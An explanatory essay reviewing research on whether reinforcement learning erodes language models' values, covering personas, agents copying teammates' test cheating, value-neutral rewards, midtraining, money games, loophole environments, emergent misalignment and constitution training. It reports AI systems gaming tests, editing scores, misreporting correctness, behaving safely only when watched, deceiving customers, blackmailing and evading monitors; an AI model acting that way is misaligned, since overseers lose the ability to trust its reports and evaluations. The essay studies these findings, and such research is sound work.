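The post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but expects it to fail. If a robot running Claude is making coffee and a baby is in its way, a friendly character will not think of kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea. RL makes a model better at both thinking of options and choosing between them. Eventually the model will face choices nobody in its training data has faced, and it will have to extend its values to cover them. People do this as they learn and reflect, but solving scored problems in mathematics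 and programming is a very different process, so the post expects it to lead to different values.

One commenter replied that the traits a model's training strengthened along the way should mostly persist, because the model doesn't suddenly discover that it is superintelligent and have to guess how such a being would behave. This is only partly reassuring, because a character that was only pretending to care about people would persist too, and might stop pretending once it had enough power. Another commenter pointed out that humans who made themselves far more intelligent would have no examples to follow either. Human growth is therefore not a proven standard that RL fails to meet.

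*AI 2027*, a fictional but detailed forecast, describes how RL could gradually erode a model's values. A company succeeds in training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. It then trains the model to complete long tasks, for which perfect honesty does not earn the highest scores. The model's idea of honesty narrows until convenient phrasing no longer counts as lying, and finishing a task starts to matter more than telling the truth. Gathering resources and impressing people begin as ways to be helpful, but the model pursues them so often that they become goals in themselves. After still more training, a later model treats its remaining principles as obstacles to its goals, much as a chief executive might treat regulations that get in the way of profit.

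These changes resemble the excuses that researchers have described in sales firms, so the forecast does not clearly contradict the persona account. The Assistant could remain a human-like character but become a worse one, in which case evidence about people would still be useful. The forecast is a guess about the future and expresses great uncertainty about what goals would emerge.

A further difficulty is that scores depend only on behaviour, so a model that is nice and one that only pretends to be nice will earn the same score if they behave identically during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* argues that this allows a model's character to drift, especially when RL uses as much computing power as pretraining. It also suggests that if many motives lead to the same high-scoring behaviour, developers could encourage the good ones without lowering the score, for instance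 by discarding attempts in which the model's written reasoning shows a bad motive. The post acknowledges that a model might only learn to describe its motives more favourably. Bliss's law students did something similar when they gave reasons they did not find convincing for joining large firms.

With enough RL, the reasoning a model writes while working can become harder for people to read, and no ordinary human character writes like that. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes this as the clearest sign that RL does more than choose between characters. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether their account predicts readable reasoning, because the network may treat this text as a calculation and not as the Assistant's thoughts. Unreadable reasoning also doesn't show that a model's values have changed, though it makes that harder to check.

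Comparisons with people are therefore most useful for models whose RL has built on a human-like character without replacing it. The critics' case is mostly theoretical, but Marks and colleagues accept its central premise, that RL can create goals that don't belong to any persona. Nobody has shown how much RL it would take to do this in a language model.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

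Models also react to their surroundings without further training. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) found that two small models rated the wrongness of the same acts differently depending on the user's professional role. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used a larger set of experiments to test whether AI agents pick up cheating from teammates, as financial advisers seem to from new colleagues.

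The agents had to solve programming problems, but each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were instructed not to bypass the tests or write code tailored to them, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

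The models' weights never changed, so this is closer to situational adjustment than to a change in values. To test how long the effect lasted, Vaid gave agents a second problem and an empty record.

| Who solved the second problem | After seeing an accepted cheat | After seeing an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% cheated | 32% cheated |
| A fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% cheated | 32% cheated |

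The influence carried over to a new task but mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. Researchers can't erase a banker's earlier experience in this way. The effect might last longer if developers used such conversations as training data, but Vaid leaves that question open.

Much of the effect appeared without a teammate. When Vaid told lone agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and were not told this. Approval also affected whether agents copied a cheat. They copied an accepted cheat 96 percent of the time, but only 68 percent of the time if the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision.

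A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to cheat, which seems to matter even when the cheat is not approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Studies of financial advisers could not separate the effect of learning a technique from that of learning that colleagues tolerate it. Vaid's results suggest that both affect AI agents, at least on programming problems with a faulty test. When the record did not label the cheat as accepted, an honest teammate's warning reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84.

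Unlike some other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in value training may partly explain this, but cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Results from one model may therefore not apply to others, even later ones from the same company.

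Cheating has also spread among agents outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a platform that automatically stored every mathematical proof its checker accepted, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

Outside a controlled experiment, however, selection can be as hard to rule out for AI agents as for people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been the most inclined to follow its advice.

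## Training for skill when the reward is neutral toward values

In Vaid's experiments, a model could pass the faulty tests only by cheating. Most capability RL isn't supposed to work like that. In a mathematics problem, for example, being kind or honest shouldn't make a correct answer more or less likely. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* proves that, under certain conditions, this kind of training leaves a model's values unchanged.

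### When success and safety are unrelated

Developers often add a penalty to RL that discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. Training then aims for the highest value of

average success − β × drift

where drift measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets how much drift costs. Suppose we sort a model's possible responses to one prompt into kinds. Each kind r has a chance g(r) of succeeding at the task and a chance s(r) of being safe. The paper proves that the best trade-off between success and drift multiplies the starting probability of each kind by a weight,

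w(r) = exp(g(r)/β)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Kinds of response that succeed more often become more common, especially if β is small. It follows that

change in average safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

Here E[w] is the average weight, and Cov(s, w) is the covariance of safety and weight across the starting model's responses. The covariance is positive if safer responses tend to succeed more often and negative if they tend to succeed less often. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and training doesn't change how safe the model is.

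Take a model that answers honestly 90 percent of the time, and let β be 0.5. The success rates in the table are invented.

| Honest answers succeed | Dishonest answers succeed | Weights (honest, dishonest) | Honest answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.72, 2.72 | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 2.72, 4.95 | 83% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.22, 6.05 | 65% |

In the second row, honest answers count for 0.9 × 2.72 = 2.45 and dishonest ones for 0.1 × 4.95 = 0.50, so honest answers make up 83 percent of the total. The calculation treats each kind's success rate as fixed. If training could also raise the share of successful answers within each kind, the honest share would fall less, to 86 percent in the second row and 69 percent in the third.

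The proof assumes that safety and success are unrelated, and a developer can't assume this just because the reward doesn't include values. The paper also gives a worst-case limit for when the assumption fails, but the limit is loose. In the third row, it allows honesty to fall by 85 points, when the actual fall is 25.

A second limitation, which matters more for the comparison with professions, is that the formula only describes how a model's responses change on the prompts used in training. People who worry about law school worry that learning contract law will change how students behave outside contract law. Similarly, training on algebra adjusts weights that a model also uses when someone asks about a dying parent, and the formula doesn't predict what happens to those responses.

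The drift penalty also can't have done much to protect the models in the paper's own experiments, because the researchers set β at 0.001 or lower. At 0.001, if dishonest answers succeeded one percentage point more often, their weight would be about 22,000 times as large, and a model trained to the optimum would be honest less than 0.1 percent of the time. If such models stay safe, it must be because safety and success are unrelated, or because training stops long before the optimum.

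### Harmful requests after training in mathematics and coding

The experiments compared several versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, before and after training. The researchers put 1,418 harmful requests to each version, and a second model judged whether the responses were harmful. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points after RL on mathematics or coding. It rose by about 25 points in two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The table shows results for the largest set, of 1,000 requests.

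| Starting model | Later training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math 7B | RL, mathematics (first method) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Math 7B | RL, mathematics (second method) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Instruct 7B | RL, coding | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Instruct 7B | RL, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Instruct 32B | RL, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Instruct 32B | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
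| Instruct 32B | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The average combines changes in opposite directions. The large improvements came from a mathematics model that already gave harmful answers to most harmful requests before the training, so it had little safe behavior to lose. The "Instruct" models are a better test because they had already been trained to behave as assistants. The larger one became about 6 points more harmful on these requests, more than chance would easily produce, but it hardly changed on the four smaller sets.

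That model also learned very little. Its score rose from 81.6 to 82.2 percent on competition mathematics problems and from 13.3 to 16.7 percent on a much harder contest. The two models trained by imitation scored 60 and 53 percent on the harder contest, but they also became more harmful. Because they learned so much more, the comparison doesn't show that RL would have been safer if it had taught the model as much. The best counterexample to skill and harm rising together is the mathematics model, which went from 66 to 90 percent on school problems while becoming less harmful on average. Refusing harmful requests is also only one trained behaviour, and a model could keep refusing them while becoming less honest.

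### Maze agents that keep an earlier goal

The theorem doesn't cover situations outside training, and a language model can meet far too many of these for anyone to test them all. Brown and Young (2026) used a world small enough to test thoroughly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They used RL to train simple networks to find an object in a maze, where each object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. An agent might learn to find blue crosses in the first stage and red rings in the second. The second stage contained no blue crosses, so none of its rewards depended on whether the agent would pursue them.

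Brown and Young analysed 108 agents, 96 of which had gone through two stages. They put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects that included a colour and two shapes no agent had seen in training. They then gave each object a score, like a chess rating. In 90 percent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even in these unfamiliar mazes.

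Agents kept valuing the features of their first goal after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's attraction to it and made the agent value new features less. For example, an agent that learned to find blue crosses and then red crosses would value crosses even more, but would care much less about red than if its first goal had been a ring. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. This is a little like the corresponsive principle in personality research, which holds that work strengthens the traits that led someone to it, except that the agents didn't choose their second task.

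The finding suggests that a model's first values can survive later training that ignores them, and can affect what the model learns from that training. Brown and Young could predict agents' preferences fairly well from their training history with a simple mathematical model. But these agents' "values" are attractions to colours and shapes. Both stages also lasted three million steps, so we can't infer from the experiment what would happen if brief value training came before very long capability RL.

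### A task that fits two motives

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They used midtraining, which continues pretraining with documents about the values a developer wants, usually before the model learns to act as an assistant. Their documents described an invented world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter requiring them to give each run to the qualified crew that has had the fewest that year, and others on documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crew.

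Both models then learned the job from the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew. Afterwards, the researchers tested them on cases where the two pointed to different crews. The models' choices depended on what they had read before the training. The model that had read about the charter chose the charter's crew 90 percent of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

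Most of this influence disappeared when the researchers replaced imitation with RL. In the model used for this comparison, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after imitation, relative to a control model, but by only 8 points after RL. Both RL-trained models came to favour the cheapest crew by a small majority. These models answered without writing out their reasoning. When models reasoned in writing, the charter documents made a moderate difference before RL and a slightly smaller one after it.

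The reward was neutral by design, since following the charter correctly earned as much as minimizing the cost. The models may have drifted toward profit because it is easier. Finding the lowest price takes one comparison, while applying the charter means checking each crew's skill, specialty and recent work. A model that tries to follow the charter will make more mistakes, so RL will favour the simpler method even though it never penalizes the charter. Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, safety and success can be related whenever acting on a value is harder than ignoring it, and the reassuring case of the theorem doesn't apply.

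The models that reasoned in writing often quoted the charter, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

A reward that is almost neutral may also have a large effect. When Baines and colleagues returned to imitation training and replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, charter-following fell from 90 to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still recited the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit about as often as before. Some of Bliss's law students likewise called themselves public interest lawyers while applying to large firms. A developer who only asked this model about its values would have missed the change. But most of these results come from a single training run each, and a shipping charter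 that a model has only just read about may be easier to dislodge than honesty, which appears throughout its pretraining.

### Compassion toward animals

A model's concern for animals is useful for studying how values wear off, because ordinary training hardly addresses it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, researchers generated a few thousand documents, such as institutional reports, that linked AI assistants with concern for animals. The documents described attention to welfare as a practice of sophisticated institutions that leads to better results, but never told the model to care about animals. A model trained on them scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content, although the first model had seen about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples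 of unrelated instruction tuning.

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of the later training matters. They took one small model already trained on such documents and trained copies of it on either coding or general helpfulness, such as brainstorming and answering questions. The table shows scores on 30 English questions about animals.

| Subject of later training | After fine-tuning on examples | After RL |
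|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |
| General helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |

In one question, a farmer asks about culling wild horses that are damaging the pasture. The output from the model fine-tuned on coding scored 100 percent. It described culling as possibly the most effective option, but also discussed humane methods, fertility control and adoption. The output from the model fine-tuned on helpfulness gave advice on permits and costs, and scored zero.

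The fine-tuning results fit the idea that a skill is less likely to change a value if practising it has little to do with that value. Coding examples seldom raise ethical questions, whereas helpfulness examples often touch on subjects where a person might mention an animal's interests, and they teach the model to give users what they asked for. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness and compassion also compete for the same parts of the network, but they did not look inside the model to check. The pattern held in other languages, even though all the later training was in English.

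The RL results are much less encouraging. Training on coding lowered the compassion score less than training on helpfulness, but still halved it with only 1,500 prompts. Unlike in typical capability RL, a second model trained to predict human preferences scored the programs, and nobody ran them to check whether they worked. We therefore don't know how RL with real tests would have affected this model's compassion. The coding and helpfulness runs also used different scoring models, so the subject may not explain the difference between their results.

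Some of the damage from helpfulness training may also be a general loss of ability. Two of the 20 responses the researchers inspected were partly incoherent, and the model's score on control questions fell from 56 to 22 percent, while coding training raised it to 78 percent. Because the study compared only two training subjects, it can't separate harm from the helpfulness data from protection by the coding data. The evidence for a claim about moral reasoning in general is even weaker. Each of two runs used 67 English questions. The coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points in one run but by only 2.8 points in the other, a gap that could be chance.

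### Value training in larger models

Kutasov and colleagues report that value training can survive RL in one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Training a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, had reduced how often it resorted to blackmail in a test from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers then gave the same RL to four copies of a model, three of which had first read such documents. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth, and their behaviour continued to improve.

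But the RL in this experiment used tasks chosen to make the model less harmful, so it rewarded the same values that the documents taught. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether RL with a value-neutral reward would erode those values.

The same research suggests another way gains in skill can cause trouble. Nearly all the value training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations. The models behaved well in conversation but sometimes resorted to blackmail when they worked as agents with access to tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the value training had never covered this kind of work, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs. They think capability training had not damaged the models' values. Part of their evidence is that even the copy without the documents improved during RL, but that RL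 targeted harmlessness, so the result can't rule out damage from capability training. They also warn that the variety of tasks in capability RL is growing quickly, so value training that was broad enough for one model may be too narrow for the next.

A 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues offers a more direct test. It examined training against scheming, which includes secretly breaking rules and deliberately underperforming. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that the benefits of that training weakened only slightly under further reinforcement learning for capabilities.

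OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is less favourable. It builds on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tested whether training a model on text about misbehaving AIs makes it misbehave. OpenAI's researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action in a difficult situation, one on as many about AIs that chose the wrong action, and one on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training, which makes the study one of the most direct tests of neutral training on a model of commercial size.

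The documents still affected answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled them. The model trained on documents about good AIs scored highest and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored lowest, although the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, these two models mostly behaved alike, and on one benchmark the one trained on documents about bad AIs did better. When the models worked as agents, all three behaved about equally well on average.

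OpenAI says the effects tend to disappear during the later training. It may also be that the documents never had much influence on conversations or agents' work, so RL had little to erase. Developers need to repeat or protect the value training if RL erases values, but they need better documents if the values never spread beyond questions that resemble the documents.

The same experiment is also some evidence against the fear that capability RL makes models worse. In conversation, the models' behaviour improved during RL on every test except one about blackmail, even though the reward did not favour good behaviour. The models may have become better at working out what a good answer would be, a skill that need not reflect a change in values.

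How developers instil a value may affect how long it lasts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, one of which was trained on documents about its intended values before it was trained on examples of good behaviour. The researchers then trained both on harmless, unrelated material. Both drifted back toward the original model's behaviour and recovered some lost ability on science questions, but the version trained on the documents drifted less. This result comes from a single training run. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers used RL to teach beneficial traits in realistic situations, and the improvements extended beyond the subjects of the training. Khursheed and colleagues report that these models also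 resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model trained with equal computing power. If values taught by RL can withstand training that opposes them, they may well withstand training that ignores them, but evidence of the first does not establish the second.

### Reasoning models in money games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which developers typically train with a lot of capability RL. Models from four companies played money games, 100 times for each game. In the public goods game, each of four players chooses whether to keep some points or contribute them. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally, so players get back only half of their own contribution, but everyone does better if everyone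 contributes. The table shows each ordinary model's result followed by the reasoning model's.

| Models compared | Share given away in a dictator game | Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in a public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
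| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning model was less generous in every comparison, and several of the gaps were much larger than the gap between economics majors and other students in Frank and colleagues' experiments. In repeated games, groups of only o1 earned less than a fifth as much as groups of GPT-4o.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy had 20 tokens per round and could join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. Ordinary models contributed between 14 and 19 tokens on average. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5, and in 69 percent of its decisions it gave a quarter of its tokens or less.

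Comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't establish that training a model to reason makes it selfish, because their developer may also have changed the pretraining data, the value training or the preferred style of answer. The same weakness affects comparisons of economics majors with other students, who may have differed from the start. DeepSeek's models show why the starting point matters. R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but the ordinary V3 had cooperated only 3 times in 100.

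The Claude comparison uses the same model with thinking switched on or off. Cooperation fell slightly with thinking on, from 100 to 96 percent and from 99 to 93 percent, although the model gave away noticeably less in the dictator game. This comparison rules out selection, but it measures the effect of thinking for longer on one occasion. It can't measure the effect of training, because the weights are the same in both conditions.

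Other comparisons within a single model disagree. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding, its contributions in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 percent. However, GPT-4o had written the steps itself from the game's instructions, and in the example the researchers describe, the last step was to "ensure self-interest". In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o3-mini contributed more when set to reason harder: 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At the high setting it also became erratic, giving at least three-quarters of its tokens in 66 percent of decisions and a quarter or less in 30 percent.

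The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game also have textbook solutions (to defect and to contribute nothing), which a model trained to find correct answers may simply give. The dictator game is a better test of generosity, because the player doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. The reasoning models gave less in that game too, by 8 to 21 percentage points. The gap was much smaller than in the other two games for the OpenAI and Google models, but not for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

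Testing one model on the same games before and after capability RL, with the same thinking time, would avoid the selection problem, but neither study did this.

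## Training for skill when the reward favours breaking the values

Developers can easily reward misconduct by accident. If a coding task counts as solved when the program passes its tests, a model can pass by ending the test run before anything is checked. A model that writes advertisements may win more customers by exaggerating, and a model that grades its own answers can report that they are all correct. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* uses a medical chatbot that earns part of its reward through sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

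In all these cases, dishonest attempts succeed more often than honest ones. The covariance formula in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* implies that training should then make the model less honest, even though nobody intended to reward dishonesty. It is unclear whether the damage stays within the task or spreads to the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Models trained to sell and persuade

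El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with an incentive similar to a salesperson's commission. For each of 1,024 real product descriptions, a model wrote competing sales pitches. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty customers with different life stories, and each chose the pitch they preferred. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to imitate the pitch that most customers had chosen, a simpler method than standard RL. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

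El and Zou did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and news posts for simulated social media users. The instructions told the models to stay truthful. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the models' messages about new products, candidates and events for misconduct. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

El and Zou's headline result for sales is that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3 percent means that customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's 56.3 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be a tie. The 14.0 percent is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The two figures come from different versions of the training, and in the version that gained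 6.3 points, misleading pitches rose by 5.7 percent.

A rise of three in a thousand could easily be noise. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 2.54 percent both before and after training. The table shows the share of messages flagged for each kind of misconduct, before and after the version of training that included customers' comments.

| Misconduct | Qwen before, after | Llama before, after |
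|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, and that overall pattern is better evidence than any single figure. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, the largest change, but the same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts. When El and Zou repeated the work with customers described only by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation and populism again rose on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

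The study also doesn't show that deception won customers over. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but gained less than one point in sales. Llama's gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, but it may have come mostly from livelier writing.

Simulated customers know only what the pitch tells them. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can use outside knowledge, might punish invented claims. The Indian insurance agents likewise gave better advice to customers who seemed to know about insurance. A model's honesty after this kind of training may therefore depend on how well its audience can check its claims.

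### Four environments with loopholes

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, used RL itself. The researchers built four training environments, each with a loophole they never told the models to exploit. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the environments.

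In the first environment, harmful requests were written in a different style from harmless ones. Models learned to behave safely when a request looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like ordinary use. IBM Research compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which polluted less during emissions tests. In the second, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were right. When audits were rare, they learned to report that their answers were right whether or not they were. The third scored summaries by how many words they shared with a reference text, and models learned to increase the overlap in ways that made the summaries less useful. In the fourth, models submitted their work in a file that also contained the score, and they learned to change the score.

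In some cases, a model's normal score stayed level or improved while it used the loopholes more and more. A developer who tracked only that score would think the training was going well.

According to the paper's abstract, the learned exploits transferred to other tasks in "structured but limited ways" and passed to models trained to imitate an exploiting model. In several cases, exploits learned through RL were harder to remove than those learned by imitation. IBM Research, which employs the lead researcher, describes the exploits as behaving like general skills, but the abstract's more cautious wording is the better guide. It supports the idea that a model can learn a family of related tricks, which is much narrower than a change in its values.

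### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Some narrow training has much broader effects. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, as *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same effect with reinforcement learning later that year. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. This is close to the worst fear about professional training, that someone who learns to cut corners at work becomes a worse person everywhere.

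According to the persona account, secretly writing insecure code is evidence that the assistant is malicious, but writing it on request would not be. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on the same code, with prompts that asked for it, did not become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this remedy inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it also worked in reinforcement learning, where the prompt told the model that cheating on the tests was acceptable.

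Jose and Stastny repeated this with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model, and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. By the end of training, models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. In other tests, they were also more likely to frame a colleague for misconduct or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated on the coding problems, but they scored about the same on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

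However, the permission may need to be attached to the act itself. Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the permission in advance, by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as useful because it helps developers find flaws. The model came to describe such cheating favourably and defended this view in debate. After RL, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on these documents.

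Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character. Other documents worked as intended. They connected cheating with particular ethical views that the model had not linked to it before, and the model that had learned to cheat then expressed those views. So documents seem better at creating associations than at breaking them. More importantly for measuring values, the model's stated opinion of cheating did not predict how learning to cheat would affect the model.

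It is uncertain how often cheating spreads into broader misconduct. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). The models learned to cheat fairly reliably but did not consistently become broadly misaligned. In one of the worst runs, a small model framed a colleague in 65 percent of tests. The largest model changed little when the prompt described the exploits, and it became less misaligned in another version of the experiment.

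Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large open models on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. The models cheated in new environments too, and one often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but neither became severely misaligned. Whether learning to cheat makes a model severely misaligned may depend on what the model already associates with cheating. That would fit the persona account, but these studies differ in too many ways to confirm it.

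Inoculation prompting is also less certain to work than it first appeared. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in their models. The full title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026) states that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind "contextual triggers". If so, a model could pass ordinary evaluations and still misbehave when it meets a trigger. Inoculation prompting also leaves the cheating in place, and can speed it up. When developers know the training tests are broken, the simplest remedy is to repair them.

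### A constitution and a reward for breaking it

In most of these experiments, the researchers did not first train the model to have a character they had chosen. Khursheed and colleagues did so in November 2026, which makes their study the closest counterpart to a person with firm principles who takes a job that rewards breaking them. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and wrote a constitution with five rules, which required the model to avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. They included the last two rules because the original model had neither preference, so any later loss would be easy to see.

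The researchers taught the constitution in three stages, using documents about the rules, then example answers, then RL in which another model judged whether answers followed the rules. They wrote three versions of the constitution. The first gave no reason for the rules, the second presented them as binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. After training, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company, and they gave fewer harmful answers than the original model. But in a test of harmful actions at work, the rate rose from 2.4 to 9.6 percent in the model trained on the second version.

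Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. They still rewarded the models for refusing the same requests in ordinary wording. The table compares the original model, which had OpenAI's safety training but not the constitution, with the models that had learned the constitution, on new requests in the rewarded style.

| | Original model | Models taught the constitution |
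|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before this RL | 8% | 1% or less |
| Harmful answers halfway through | 82% | 60% |
| Harmful answers at the end | 92% | 85–91% |
| Harmful answers at the end whose reasoning argued that the rules did not apply | 34% | 92% |

The constitution slowed the training but did not stop it. A model taught the same constitution without the rule against harm resisted the training about as well, so that rule accounted for little of the slowing. When the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on all other requests, the share of harmful answers still reached 65 percent. Reminding the trained models of their constitution just before they answered reduced harmful answers somewhat, but most of the training's effect remained.

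In a second experiment, the models worked on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The researchers then gave them new tasks that they could pass only by cheating. On one set, the original model's cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent, while the model with assigned rules reached 52 percent and the one with rules based on loyalty to America reached 13 percent. Across all the tests, however, giving reasons made little consistent difference, and repeated runs varied widely, so the large gap between the last two models may not reflect a benefit from reasons.

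On one set of tasks, automatic monitors missed more cheating by the taught models than by the original model, mostly because the taught models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. On tasks where every model cheated, the monitors caught cheating about equally well for all the models.

### What survived, and what ordinary training wore away

Some of the taught character survived outside the behaviour the reward favoured. After learning to cheat at coding, the taught models cheated about half as often as the original model on a set of mostly written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases. After learning to give harmful answers, they lied barely more than before when pressed to state something false, whereas the original model lied more. The preference for the listed cheeses also mostly survived, though the preference for America often did not.

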